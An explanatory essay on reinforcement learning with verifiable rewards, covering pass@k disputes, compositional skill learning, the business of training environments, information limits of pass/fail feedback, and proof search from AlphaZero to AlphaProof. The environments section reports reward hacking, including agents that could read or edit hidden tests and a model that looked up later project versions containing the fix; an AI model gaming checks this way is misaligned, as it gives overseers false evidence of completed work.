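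pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers estimate pass@k by sampling n attempts, counting the number c that are correct, and computing 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. In the earlier example, one of the four solutions was correct, so the estimates are 0.25 for pass@1 and 0.5 for pass@2.

Imagine a test with two problems, each of which the base model solves in 2 per cent of attempts. After training, the model solves the first problem in 60 per cent of attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 30 per cent and the base model 2 per cent. More attempts cannot raise the trained model's average above 50 per cent, and the base model overtakes it at 35 attempts per problem. With 256 attempts, the base model averages about 99 per cent and the trained model 50 per cent.

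Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen and Llama base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by RLVR on mathematics. The trained versions did better with few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Tests of programming and of mathematics problems with pictures gave similar results.

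In Yue and colleagues' own training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5, while pass@256 fell. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, and can cause it to lose some of them.

A model with hundreds of attempts may guess the right number, so the team read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. At least one solution had valid reasoning for 24 of 25 problems from a school mathematics set and five of six from a competition. Guessing is even less of a concern in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests.

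Someone who reads only one answer is better off with the trained model. The base model's extra coverage over 256 attempts is useful only if something can pick out the right answer, which OpenAI's 2024 olympiad system mostly failed to do.

By contrast, a Qwen model distilled on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every k tested. Training on another model's solutions may weaken general skills, as Huan and colleagues found, but those solutions can also contain methods that the learner would almost never produce itself.

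### Replies to the pass@k result

One reply is that the training was too short. NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and on a wider variety of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt.

Yin and colleagues found that their trained models beat the base model on competition mathematics at every k up to 32, where k is the number of attempts per problem. This is consistent with the results of Yue and colleagues, whose base models sometimes needed hundreds of attempts to catch up.

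Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested for new skills more directly by controlling what the model knew beforehand. They made up functions that transform strings of letters, 24 of them according to *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which reuses the task. They first taught a model to predict the output of each function on its own. Then they trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the result of another, written g(f(x)).

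The model learned to handle new pairs of functions and chains of more than two. The skill also carried over to a different task without practice at combining that task's operations, if the model already knew the basic ones. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results. Yuan and colleagues explain in a post about the work that reinforcement learning on single functions did not teach the model to combine them either.

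Yuan and colleagues also criticise the use of pass@k on problems that the base model can already solve with enough attempts. In the two-problem example, once the base model reaches 99 per cent, no trained model can be more than one percentage point ahead, whatever it has learned. They argue that a fair test needs problems on which the base model does badly even with many attempts.

*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes such a test. The researchers pre-trained a small model on known rules for rewriting symbols, so they knew exactly what it had seen. After reinforcement learning, it solved new problems that the pre-trained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Training the model to imitate its own correct answers helped at first and then stopped helping. Both methods train on the model's own outputs, so this on-policy training alone does not explain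 why reinforcement learning went further. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning also makes wrong answers less likely, while imitation uses only correct ones.

### Practising combinations

Other experiments support the finding that a model has to practise combining skills as well as using each one separately. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on each above 69 per cent, but the models usually failed problems that needed two of the skills together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that gains on single skills may not be enough for combined tasks, and that training on combined tasks also improves the single skills.

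*Composition-RL* (2026) chains mathematics problems together by making the answer to one an input to the next. Training on chains of two problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three to 69.4 per cent, compared with 40.3 per cent after ordinary training on single problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78.4 and 58.5 per cent.

It is less clear whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to chain problems without earlier examples. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five arithmetic problems made no progress unless earlier SFT had included some chains of two, even though it could solve each problem separately. The paper notes that this conflicts with the result from Yuan and colleagues. The length of the chains may explain some of the difference. Errors build up over a long chain,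 as they did in the Tower of Hanoi, so a model that seldom passes a result on correctly might sometimes earn a reward for a chain of two but almost never for a chain of five.

The structure of a combination can matter as well as its length. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown and examined the structure of their solutions. The models learned to solve larger puzzles than they had practised, including some whose solutions had an unfamiliar structure. They learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) first, and still had trouble with right-nested expressions such as a − (b × (c + d)).

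Given these results, the dispute is partly about what counts as a new skill. RLVR can teach a model to combine known operations in ways that its base model almost never managed, which is a new skill in any practical sense. None of these experiments shows a model acquiring a basic operation that it lacked at the start. But making existing steps more reliable can greatly improve performance on a whole task. If a model gets each of ten steps right half the time, it completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. If it gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, it completes the task in about 60 per cent of attempts. In a test with 256 attempts, the weaker model would probably never succeed, so the stronger model's success would look like a new ability.

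### From small open models to the largest ones

Most of the evidence comes from models of at most 32 billion parameters and from short training runs. Yin and colleagues' runs on the 4-billion-parameter model each took about three hours on eight graphics processors, whereas leading companies now spend much of their computing power on reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would let RLVR models overtake their base models at large k.

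Many of the experiments also use Qwen models, whose pre-training data Alibaba has not published, so a skill that looks new after training may have been common in that data. The made-up string functions and rewriting rules are less likely to have appeared there, but they are very different from legal work or medicine.

The effect of model size is also uncertain. Hu and colleagues found that in larger models trained with reinforcement learning, gains in the trained field grew faster than gains elsewhere. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models transferred more after supervised fine-tuning. Both results could be true because the training methods differ.

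Outsiders can't repeat these tests on the strongest models, because their developers keep the base models private and train on many fields at once. OpenAI's gold-medal scores at both the mathematical and informatics olympiads in 2025 could reflect transfer from mathematics to programming or heavy training on both, and OpenAI has not published enough about the training to tell which.

In most of these experiments, the model also wrote a single answer and received a single reward. An agent that acts over many steps gets new information from error messages or the results of its own tests. Yue and colleagues suggest that training of this kind might help models do things their base models can't.

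## Thousands of practice environments: the attempt to cover work task by task

Laboratories now do much of their reinforcement learning with agents, and a small industry has emerged to build simulated workplaces where those agents can practise. This is the most literal attempt so far to train models on every task that matters, although some of the people paying for it expect models to generalise long before they have been trained on all of them.

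### One environment, piece by piece

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the business for *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, a report for the research group Epoch AI. They use "environment" to mean a setting and the actions an agent can take in it, and "task" to mean a request plus a program that scores the result. An environment that imitates Excel can hold hundreds of tasks, such as making a table of revenue by region, but a software repair task more often has its own environment.

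Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL*, a July 2026 release from a company that sells training infrastructure, includes outline code for a repair task. The starting state is a container, a sealed-off virtual computer, holding a real software project as it stood before someone fixed a particular bug. The agent's tools come from its harness and usually include a command line and a way to edit files. The task is the text of the bug report. When the agent stops, the scoring program adds tests the agent has not seen, runs them, and gives a reward of 1 if they pass. Some of these tests failed before the original repair and must now pass, while others already passed and must still pass. Each task specifies the exact version of the project to restore at reset, so every attempt starts from the same place.

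The tests are hidden from the agent because it works in the same container as the scoring program and could otherwise read the expected answers or edit the tests until they passed. Earning the reward without doing the task is called reward hacking. In one known case, a model looked up later versions of the project, which already contained the fix. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality in an environment.

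Scoring programs can also reject correct work. Tests from the original fix may require the exact wording of an error message, so an agent that fixes the bug in another way gets no credit. Prime Intellect checks that each task's tests pass with the known fix and fail without it. This removes many broken tasks: 2,232 of 4,703 tasks passed the checks in one collection, and 6,275 of 32,079 in another. But the checks can't catch over-strict tests, because the original fix always passes its own tests.

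Models can build environments too. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had an agent do this for its V3.2 model. One task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, that day's two meals must cost less than 350 yuan in total, both restaurants must be rated at least 4.0, and the attraction must cost less than 120 yuan. The rules are looser for cheaper hotels. Finding a plan that meets all the rules is laborious, but a short program can check whether a given plan does.

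To make such a task, the agent collects data on hotels and restaurants, stores it in a database and writes functions to look it up. It then writes a simple task, a solution and a checking program. The solution may use only the look-up functions, which ensures that another agent could solve the task with the same tools. The agent makes the task harder in rounds, rewriting the solution and the checking program each time. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments.

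### What the laboratories are buying

DeepSeek-V3.2 also trained on 50,275 search tasks, 24,667 software repairs and 5,908 problems to solve by running code, bringing its total to about 85,000 tasks. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from Xiaomi, describes training on more than 100,000 code tasks. Prime Intellect's release combines 23 public collections with over 365,000 tasks: about 198,000 in software engineering, 137,600 in web search and 28,600 in terminal work. That total counts the two collections above before filtering, and includes some benchmarks. Hardly any of the tasks resemble the work of an accountant or a sales manager.

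The leading American laboratories publish less, but some prices are known. According to Barber and Denain, a task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, a replica of a website about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack perhaps $300,000. Exclusive use costs four to five times as much. *The Information* reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Mechanize, a start-up that builds environments, estimates that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on computing for each task it trains on, so a cheap but faulty task can waste more money than it saves.

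Quality control is the main obstacle to growth. Suppliers told Barber and Denain that they could find experts to write tasks, but struggled to manage them and check their work. DeepSeek has since used models to automate more of this work. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a method in which one agent picks a point in a software project's history and designs a task from it, several others attempt the task, and another inspects their attempts for factual errors and opportunities to cheat.

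### Coverage or variety

One justification for this spending is that enough tasks will eventually cover most valuable computer work. Barber and Denain's interviewees expect rapid growth in office tasks such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and making slides. One interviewee, a founder, said that laboratories choose work that is valuable and easy to measure. Mechanize, which began in 2025 with the aim of automating all paid work, builds environments based on ordinary jobs.

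The other justification is that enough variety will produce a general problem-solver that will handle tasks nobody included. Mechanize's founders have argued this too, comparing it to how GPT-3 learned to pick up new tasks from a few examples after training on enough text. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026), a position paper, argues that agents need a growing range of environments with different rules, and that more tasks under the same rules will not be enough.

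Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a similar view on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 (*Dario Amodei*). The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked why laboratories build environments for using particular programs if agents will be able to learn from context. According to *Scaling Hypothesis Holds Across Pre-Training and RL*, a summary of the interview, Amodei said the aim is broad exposure, as in pre-training, and not a complete list of skills. His example was GPT-2, which could do a simple linear regression although its developers had not trained it to. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary, Patel also suggested that the need for checkable tasks showed a lack of generality, and Amodei replied that models already generalise a good deal.

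Covering work task by task only requires a model to handle new examples of the tasks it has practised. The hoped-for general problem-solver would have to work in environments that were not in its training, and researchers have begun to measure this kind of transfer.

### Training in one environment and testing in another

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models of 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five text-based environments at a time, then tested them in all five. The table gives the larger model's scores out of 100.

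| Trained in | Score there, before → after | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 28.6 → 86.5 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (questions with a search engine) | 31.2 → 46.1 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (a crafting game) | 33.6 → 80.9 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 26.6 → 92.0 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | 67.0 → 88.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the model gained 41 points in the environments it had trained on and 3.4 points in others. But skill carried over well within a single environment. Training only on the easier WebShop tasks raised the score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

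Results for some pairs of environments differed greatly from the average. Training in SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18 points. Before training, the model tended to paste the shopper's whole request into the search box, and afterwards it picked out the important details. Training in BabyAI cut the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on the list.

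The team also trained the 7-billion-parameter model in one environment after another. It usually learned the second without forgetting the first. After training in WebShop and then TextCraft, it scored 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly higher than after TextCraft training alone, and its WebShop score barely changed. But behaviour learned in one environment could also hurt performance in another. A model trained in TextCraft scored 38.3 in WebShop, and further training in BabyAI reduced this to 23.0. Order also mattered. Training in BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score 15.6 points higher than training in SearchQA and then BabyAI.

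Training in all five environments, in sequence or mixed together, produced a model that did well in all of them. This is encouraging for covering work task by task, but it is little evidence of general problem-solving ability, because no unseen environment was left to test the model on.

Transfer looks better when the agent keeps the same tools. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) sorted practice tasks for terminal agents into eight subjects and trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on some or all of them. They tested it on about 300 other tasks covering all eight. The model solved 32.3 per cent before reinforcement learning, 53.9 per cent after training on all eight subjects, and 53.6 per cent after training on only four. After training on only debugging and systems tasks, about 800 environments in all, it reached 49.2 per cent.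 Its score on data tasks, which that training left out, rose from 29.2 to 47.7 per cent.

Yao and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mostly changes how an agent decides what to do next, using skills that it already has. To test this, they recorded which of 60 skills, such as installing a package, appeared in each attempt, and measured 12 habits, such as checking the result before finishing. Given one solved and one unsolved task, a classifier using only the habits identified the solved one 74 per cent of the time. A classifier using only the skills and the type of task did so about 55 per cent of the time, little better than guessing.

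However, a habit that predicts success may not cause it. When the team rewarded the model for checking its work, it checked more often but solved no more tasks. Penalising it for repeating nearly the same command did help.

### More environments or better ones

The same team found that many of its practice environments were faulty. An automated review of TMax, a public collection of nearly 15,000 terminal tasks, found at least one problem in more than 60 per cent of them, such as a scoring program that accepted wrong answers. Prime Intellect had already confirmed that every environment in the collection would start, a much weaker test. Yao and colleagues kept about 3,500 tasks that passed the review and that GPT-5.4 solved in at least one of two attempts.

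Training on this smaller set improved models of 2 to 27 billion parameters by more than the full collection had. The average gain was 106 per cent larger on one terminal benchmark and 30 per cent larger on another. These exact percentages are uncertain because the figures for the full collection came from its makers' report, and the two teams' set-ups differed slightly. The team that used the smaller set calls the whole recipe, including the penalty for repetition, RIVER.

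Variety can still matter once the scoring works. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, varied the number of environments, tasks and attempts separately and fitted the results to a curve:

L = K·D^(−α) + L_∞

L is the negative logarithm of the success rate, D is the number of items, K is a constant, and L_∞ is the part of L that more items cannot remove. A larger α means performance improves faster as D grows. The team distinguished new worlds, such as a different website or software project, from the same world with different tools or rules.

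| What the developer adds | α | Cut in the removable part of L from doubling it |
|---|---|---|
| New worlds | 0.44 | 26% |
| New tools or rules in the same world | 0.28 | 18% |
| New tasks | 0.24–0.27 | 15–17% |
| More attempts at the same tasks | 0.11 | 7% |

In one comparison, the team trained a model on either 64 variants of a single software project or eight variants of each of eight projects. Its success rate on projects it had not trained on was 18.0 per cent after training on one project and 26.1 per cent after training on eight.

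These results are compatible with Yao's if changing the terminal subject changes the task more than the world the agent works in. Dropping half of the subjects would then do little harm, because the agent would still practise in much the same setting. DeepSeek's results also suggest that variety helps. Training V3.2 only on DeepSeek's machine-made general tasks, which include the trip planner, improved its scores on three tool-use benchmarks with unfamiliar environments. A version trained only on search and code did not improve on those benchmarks. Xiaomi, however, reports that its code training carried over to other kinds of task.

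He et al. calculate that new worlds give the most improvement per dollar only while each costs less than about $40. A $20,000 website replica costs far more than that, so a developer on a fixed budget may do better to buy more tasks in an existing world. The calculation is based on models with at most 14 billion parameters, and the largest models may behave differently.

### How little a pass or fail tells the model

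Practice of this kind also teaches slowly. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that a model can learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of this training than per hour of pre-training. The argument uses a standard measure from information theory. If a model succeeds with probability p, the average information in a pass or fail is

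H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

When the probability of success, p, is 0.5, an attempt gives 1 bit of information on average, the most a yes-or-no result can. When p is 0.01, the average is only about 0.08 bits. A success would then give 6.6 bits, but 99 attempts in 100 are failures, which we could already expect from the model's record.

In pre-training, the model gets a correct answer at every token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but most tokens are fairly predictable from the text before them, so Ord puts the new information at about 3 bits per token for most of the training. An agent may write 10,000 tokens before it gets its single bit of feedback, which is 30,000 times less information per token than in pre-training. For a task that takes a million tokens, the factor is about 3 million, slightly beyond the top of Ord's range.

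If a model made 64 attempts at each of the 365,000 tasks in Prime Intellect's collection, the results would contain at most 23 million bits, or about 3 megabytes. On Ord's rough figures for GPT-4, pre-training provided nearly 4 terabytes, from 10 trillion tokens at 3 bits each.

This also helps explain which tasks laboratories want. A task that the model always fails or always solves provides no information. Barber and Denain's interviewees look for a success rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and may drop a task once the model solves it about 70 per cent of the time.

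Ord points out that these figures are maximums, and that a model may learn much less from either kind of training. Bits also differ in value, since it is nearly always useful to know whether a repair worked but seldom useful to know the exact wording of a hasty comment on a web forum. Partial credit can supply more than one bit per attempt, but it may not help much. He and colleagues found that rewarding at least three intermediate steps helped as much as making 1.4 to 2.1 times as many attempts, which is a small improvement compared with the gap of 30,000.

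Ord expects this kind of training to bring narrower gains than pre-training. A model could become very good at what it practises while improving little at anything else, whereas pre-training taught GPT-3 and GPT-4 many things their makers had not planned. The results from Xi's five environments fit that prediction. But if Yao and colleagues are right that training mostly changes how an agent uses the skills it already has, a few bits of information could improve its performance on many tasks. Learning not to repeat a failed command, for example, takes far less information than learning the history of the Ming dynasty, and it is useful in any terminal task.

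### The over-practised student

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival laboratory, described two students of competitive programming in an interview with Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*, November 2025). One practises for 10,000 hours, learns every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever said current models resemble the first, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more.

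Sutskever used this to explain why models do so well on difficult tests yet make odd mistakes at work, such as introducing a second bug while fixing the first, then bringing back the first while fixing the second. Developers want good scores when they release a model, so they may design environments that resemble the tests. If the model generalises poorly, its scores will overstate how useful it is.

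Patel questioned the comparison, arguing that the second student must have got that ability from somewhere and that pre-training might be the model's equivalent of a broad education. Sutskever answered that pre-training has no good human equivalent, since a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data and knows much less, but understands it more deeply. Neither offered a measurement. Xi's models look a lot like the over-practised student, with large gains in the environments they trained in and small gains elsewhere. Yao's models resemble that student less, because training in 800 environments across two subjects also improved their work in other subjects.

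### If models will soon learn on the job

A week later, Patel (2025) argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that people who expect human-level AI soon face a dilemma. If models will soon learn on the job as people do, without first practising every program they might one day need, there is no point in training them beforehand to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. If they won't, human-level AI is not close.

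One reply is that developers pay for the training once and all users share it. Suppose a model needs 1,000 tasks to become fluent in a spreadsheet program, and each task costs $2,000 plus $2,400 for computing. The total is $4.4 million, or 44 cents per user for ten million users. Teaching the same skill separately at every company would be wasteful, even if models could learn it there.

Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers and terminals, but thinks that most jobs depend on knowledge that only one workplace needs. His example comes from a dinner with a biologist who had to decide whether dots on slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell, or only looked like them. An AI researcher at the dinner said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel answers that a separate training run for the way one laboratory prepares its slides would not be worthwhile, and that the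 next small task would need another.

Some people also defend the environments as a way to build an automated AI researcher, which would work out how to make models learn efficiently. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that researchers have worked on for decades without success. He adds that an automated researcher would not need to make PowerPoint slides, so laboratories that pay for slide-making tasks must expect models to keep learning poorly on the job.

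Amodei's account of the training offers a better way to resolve the dilemma. If practising on many programs teaches a model how to approach an unfamiliar one, that practice makes learning on the job possible. Patel later moved some way towards this view. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), he credits this kind of training with producing agents that can orient themselves in an unfamiliar problem and try another approach when one fails. He still thinks models will need to keep learning after release.

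### Work that cannot be replayed

In the June essay, Patel asks why computer use, meaning work through the screens and buttons of ordinary programs, has improved more slowly than coding. Patel argues that a task must be "grindable" as well as easy to check, so that thousands of copies of an agent can attempt it from the same starting point. It is easy to check whether the right item arrived from a shop, but a developer can't send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout the way they can copy a software project a thousand times, because Amazon would block them. Patel also mentions other causes, including a shortage of good visual data in pre-training.

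The evidence supports the link between repetition and progress better than it supports the claim that progress is slow. An agent can replay tasks in WebShop, a simulated shop, any number of times, and training raised even Xi's 3-billion-parameter model's score there from 15.3 to 87.9. Scores on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs, had also risen quickly before Patel wrote. The best model completed about 12 per cent of the tasks in 2024, compared with about 72 per cent for people, and Anthropic reported 61 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. OSWorld runs on virtual machines that can be reset to a saved state, so improvement there fits Patel's argument. Neither result shows how reliably an agent would handle a live website that changes without notice.

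Patel expects models to get much better at using computers once they can themselves build accurate copies of websites and programs. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many of the copies now on sale are too buggy to be useful.

Other work can't be copied in a practice environment, because a developer can't rerun a court case, an election campaign or the first year of a business a thousand times to find out which decision determined the result. The result may also take months to arrive. For such work, a model has to rely on what it learned from tasks that developers could repeat. Patel doubts that this will be enough, partly because Amodei told him in their interview that a model trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. Patel argues that if skill does not carry over reliably from short tasks to long ones, there is little reason to expect office exercises to teach a model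 to build a company. He acknowledges that he may be reading too much into the remark.

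## Mathematical proof: search with a reliable checker

Few kinds of work suit search as well as mathematical proof, because a system can attempt a theorem any number of times from the same starting point and a program can check every step of a finished proof. Between 2024 and 2026, AI systems went from a silver-medal score in a school competition to solving one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Some of their search methods come from board games, where the rules determine the winner.

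### Tree search in Go and chess

A Go position has far too many continuations for a program to try them all. DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks to narrow them down, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself. Given a position, its network outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the chance that the player to move will win.

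The program then builds a tree of possible continuations, adding one position at a time. Each round starts at the current position. At every position s already in the tree, the program follows the move a that has the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the formula in this form. Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions the search has reached through move a, P(s,a) is the network's probability for that move, and N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried it. The sum is the total number of tries for all moves from s, and the constant c sets how much the search explores. When a round reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages and counts along the path.

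Suppose c is 1 and there are two legal moves. The search has tried move A 90 times, with an average value of 0.55, and the network gives it a probability of 0.8. It has tried move B 10 times, with an average of 0.50 and a probability of 0.2. A scores 0.55 + 0.8 × 10/91 = 0.638, and B scores 0.50 + 0.2 × 10/11 = 0.682. A looks better so far, but the program tries B next because it has examined B much less. If the new position under B has a value of 0.10, B's score falls to 0.631 and the program goes back to A. If the value is 0.90, B's score rises to 0.704 and the program continues with B.

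During training, the network learns to predict which moves the search will favour and who will win. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better examples to learn from. Search still added a great deal after 40 days of training. The network alone rated 3,055 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means about a 75 per cent chance of winning. Five seconds of search per move raised its rating to 5,185, taking it from slightly weaker than the 2015 version of AlphaGo to far stronger than the version that beat Lee.

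DeepMind then applied nearly the same method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The resulting program, AlphaZero, played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a leading chess program, winning 28 and drawing 72. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, but the evaluations from AlphaZero's neural network made up for its smaller search.

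DeepMind used the same AlphaZero algorithm for each game but trained a separate network from random weights each time, so skill at one game did not carry over to another. AlphaZero also had the exact rules, so it could work out the result of any move without playing it.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) found that in the board game Hex, more computing for search during play could make up for less during training, and vice versa. The paper's explanation is that search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

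### Three ways to search with a language model

The simplest method, familiar from the pass@k tests, is to ask a model for many independent answers and then choose among them.

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) brought tree search to language models. One test was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. GPT-4 proposed several possible first equations, then judged three times for each whether the remaining numbers could still reach 24, answering "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program kept the five most promising candidates and repeated the process for the second and third equations.

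This method solved 74 per cent of 100 fairly hard puzzles, and 45 per cent when it kept only one candidate at each step. GPT-4 solved 4 per cent when it wrote out its working in one go, and taking the most common answer from 100 such attempts raised that to only 9 per cent. About 60 per cent of the single attempts went wrong in the first equation, and GPT-4 didn't go back to correct these mistakes.

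*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that the search used roughly 280 model calls per puzzle, four for each of about 70 partial solutions. The scores are now mainly of historical interest, because models trained with reinforcement learning on checkable problems often try, test and abandon ideas within a single answer.

A third method is repeated revision, in which the model receives its earlier attempt with criticism and tries again. A coding agent does this when it reads an error message and edits its program. Revision works only as well as the criticism, which may come from a test, a person or the model itself.

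### How a small error rate spoils a large search

Suppose 2 per cent of a model's candidate answers are right. A checker accepts 95 per cent of the right answers and 5 per cent of the wrong ones, which sounds reliable. The share of accepted answers that are right is

(0.02 × 0.95) / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.28

Out of 10,000 candidates, 200 are right. The checker accepts 190 of these and 490 of the 9,800 wrong ones, so only about 28 per cent of the candidates it accepts are right. Generating more candidates doesn't change this proportion, and a search that stops at the first accepted candidate will usually stop at a wrong one.

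The share of accepted answers that are right falls on harder problems, because fewer candidates are right to begin with. If only one candidate in 10,000 is right, about 0.2 per cent of the accepted answers will be right. Even in the original example, the checker could accept no more than about one in every thousand wrong answers if 95 per cent of its accepted answers were to be right. Checking everything twice would raise the share from 28 to 88 per cent if the two checks made unrelated mistakes, but a wrong argument that is plausible enough to pass once will often pass again.

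A formal proof checker removes this problem. In Lean, the best-known system of this kind, a person or program writes both the theorem and the proof in a precise language, and a small program called the kernel verifies the logic. As long as the kernel is sound, any proof it accepts is correct, even if only one candidate in a million was. The search is then limited only by the computation needed to generate candidates.

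However, the kernel can't check whether the theorem as written in Lean means what its author intended. If someone leaves out a condition when translating a problem, the system may produce a valid proof of the wrong statement.

### Kambhampati's case for outside verifiers

Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, has long argued that language models need this kind of outside check. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) reports that on average only about 12 per cent of GPT-4's plans could be carried out without errors and reached the goal. GPT-4 did better in Blocksworld, where the task is to restack blocks into a given arrangement, solving 34.3 per cent of problems when given one example in the prompt. But its score fell to 4.3 per cent when the team disguised the names of the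 objects and actions. Disguising the names makes no difference to an ordinary planning program, and Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that the models were mostly recalling plans that resembled the problem.

They also found that GPT-4 scored lower on graph colouring when it criticised and revised its own answers. The task is to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. GPT-4 was as bad at checking colourings as at producing them. Its score fell because it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and ended with a wrong one.

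They propose a loop in which the language model suggests a plan, outside programs check it and report the errors, and the model tries again. Within 15 rounds, this raised the Blocksworld score to 82 per cent and brought the score on a set of delivery problems to 70 per cent. With disguised names, the Blocksworld score reached only about 10 per cent, because GPT-4 seldom suggested a working plan for the checkers to approve.

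The same paper criticises Tree of Thoughts. A program that checks whether an expression equals 24 is easy to write, but for most problems, writing a checker, or a simulator to replace it, takes substantial work.

Later results overturned the claim that language models can't plan alone. In September 2024 Kambhampati's group tested OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview. Without an outside checker, it solved 97.8 per cent of the ordinary Blocksworld problems and 52.8 per cent of the disguised ones. There is still a good case for verifiers, because users can't tell which plans are faulty without checking them, and the drop on disguised problems shows that the model's accuracy depended on familiar wording.

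### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which combined a language model, AlphaZero's search and Lean's checking. The network receives the current state of a Lean proof instead of a board position. This state lists the known facts and the goals still to prove. A move is a tactic, a short command that advances the proof. For instance, to prove that there is a prime number larger than n, one tactic might define p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. The remaining goal would be to show that p is larger than n.

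The network has 3 billion parameters. DeepMind pre-trained it on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then fine-tuned it on about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. Reinforcement learning required far more problems than people had translated into Lean, so the team trained a Gemini model to translate more. This model turned about a million problems into 80 million formal statements, with several versions of each.

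On a test set of 50 Olympiad problems, the translator translated 60 per cent correctly at the first attempt. Mistakes did little harm in training, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that the system can try to prove or disprove. AlphaProof chose at random whether to attempt a proof or a disproof, and the network trained on those that Lean accepted. The main training run used about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips), and the translation used another 100,000.

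The search uses the same selection formula as AlphaZero, with one change to Q. Since a proof has no opponent, the network estimates how many steps remain, and

Q = γ^(T − 1)

where T is that number of steps and γ is a constant below 1. If γ were 0.9, a goal two steps from completion would have a Q of 0.9, and one ten steps away would have a Q of 0.39. When a tactic splits a goal into several parts, the system has to prove all of them, so the formula uses 1 − Q and the search turns first to the part that looks hardest. AlphaProof also never has to commit to a move. It can return to any earlier point in the proof until it succeeds or runs out of computing time.

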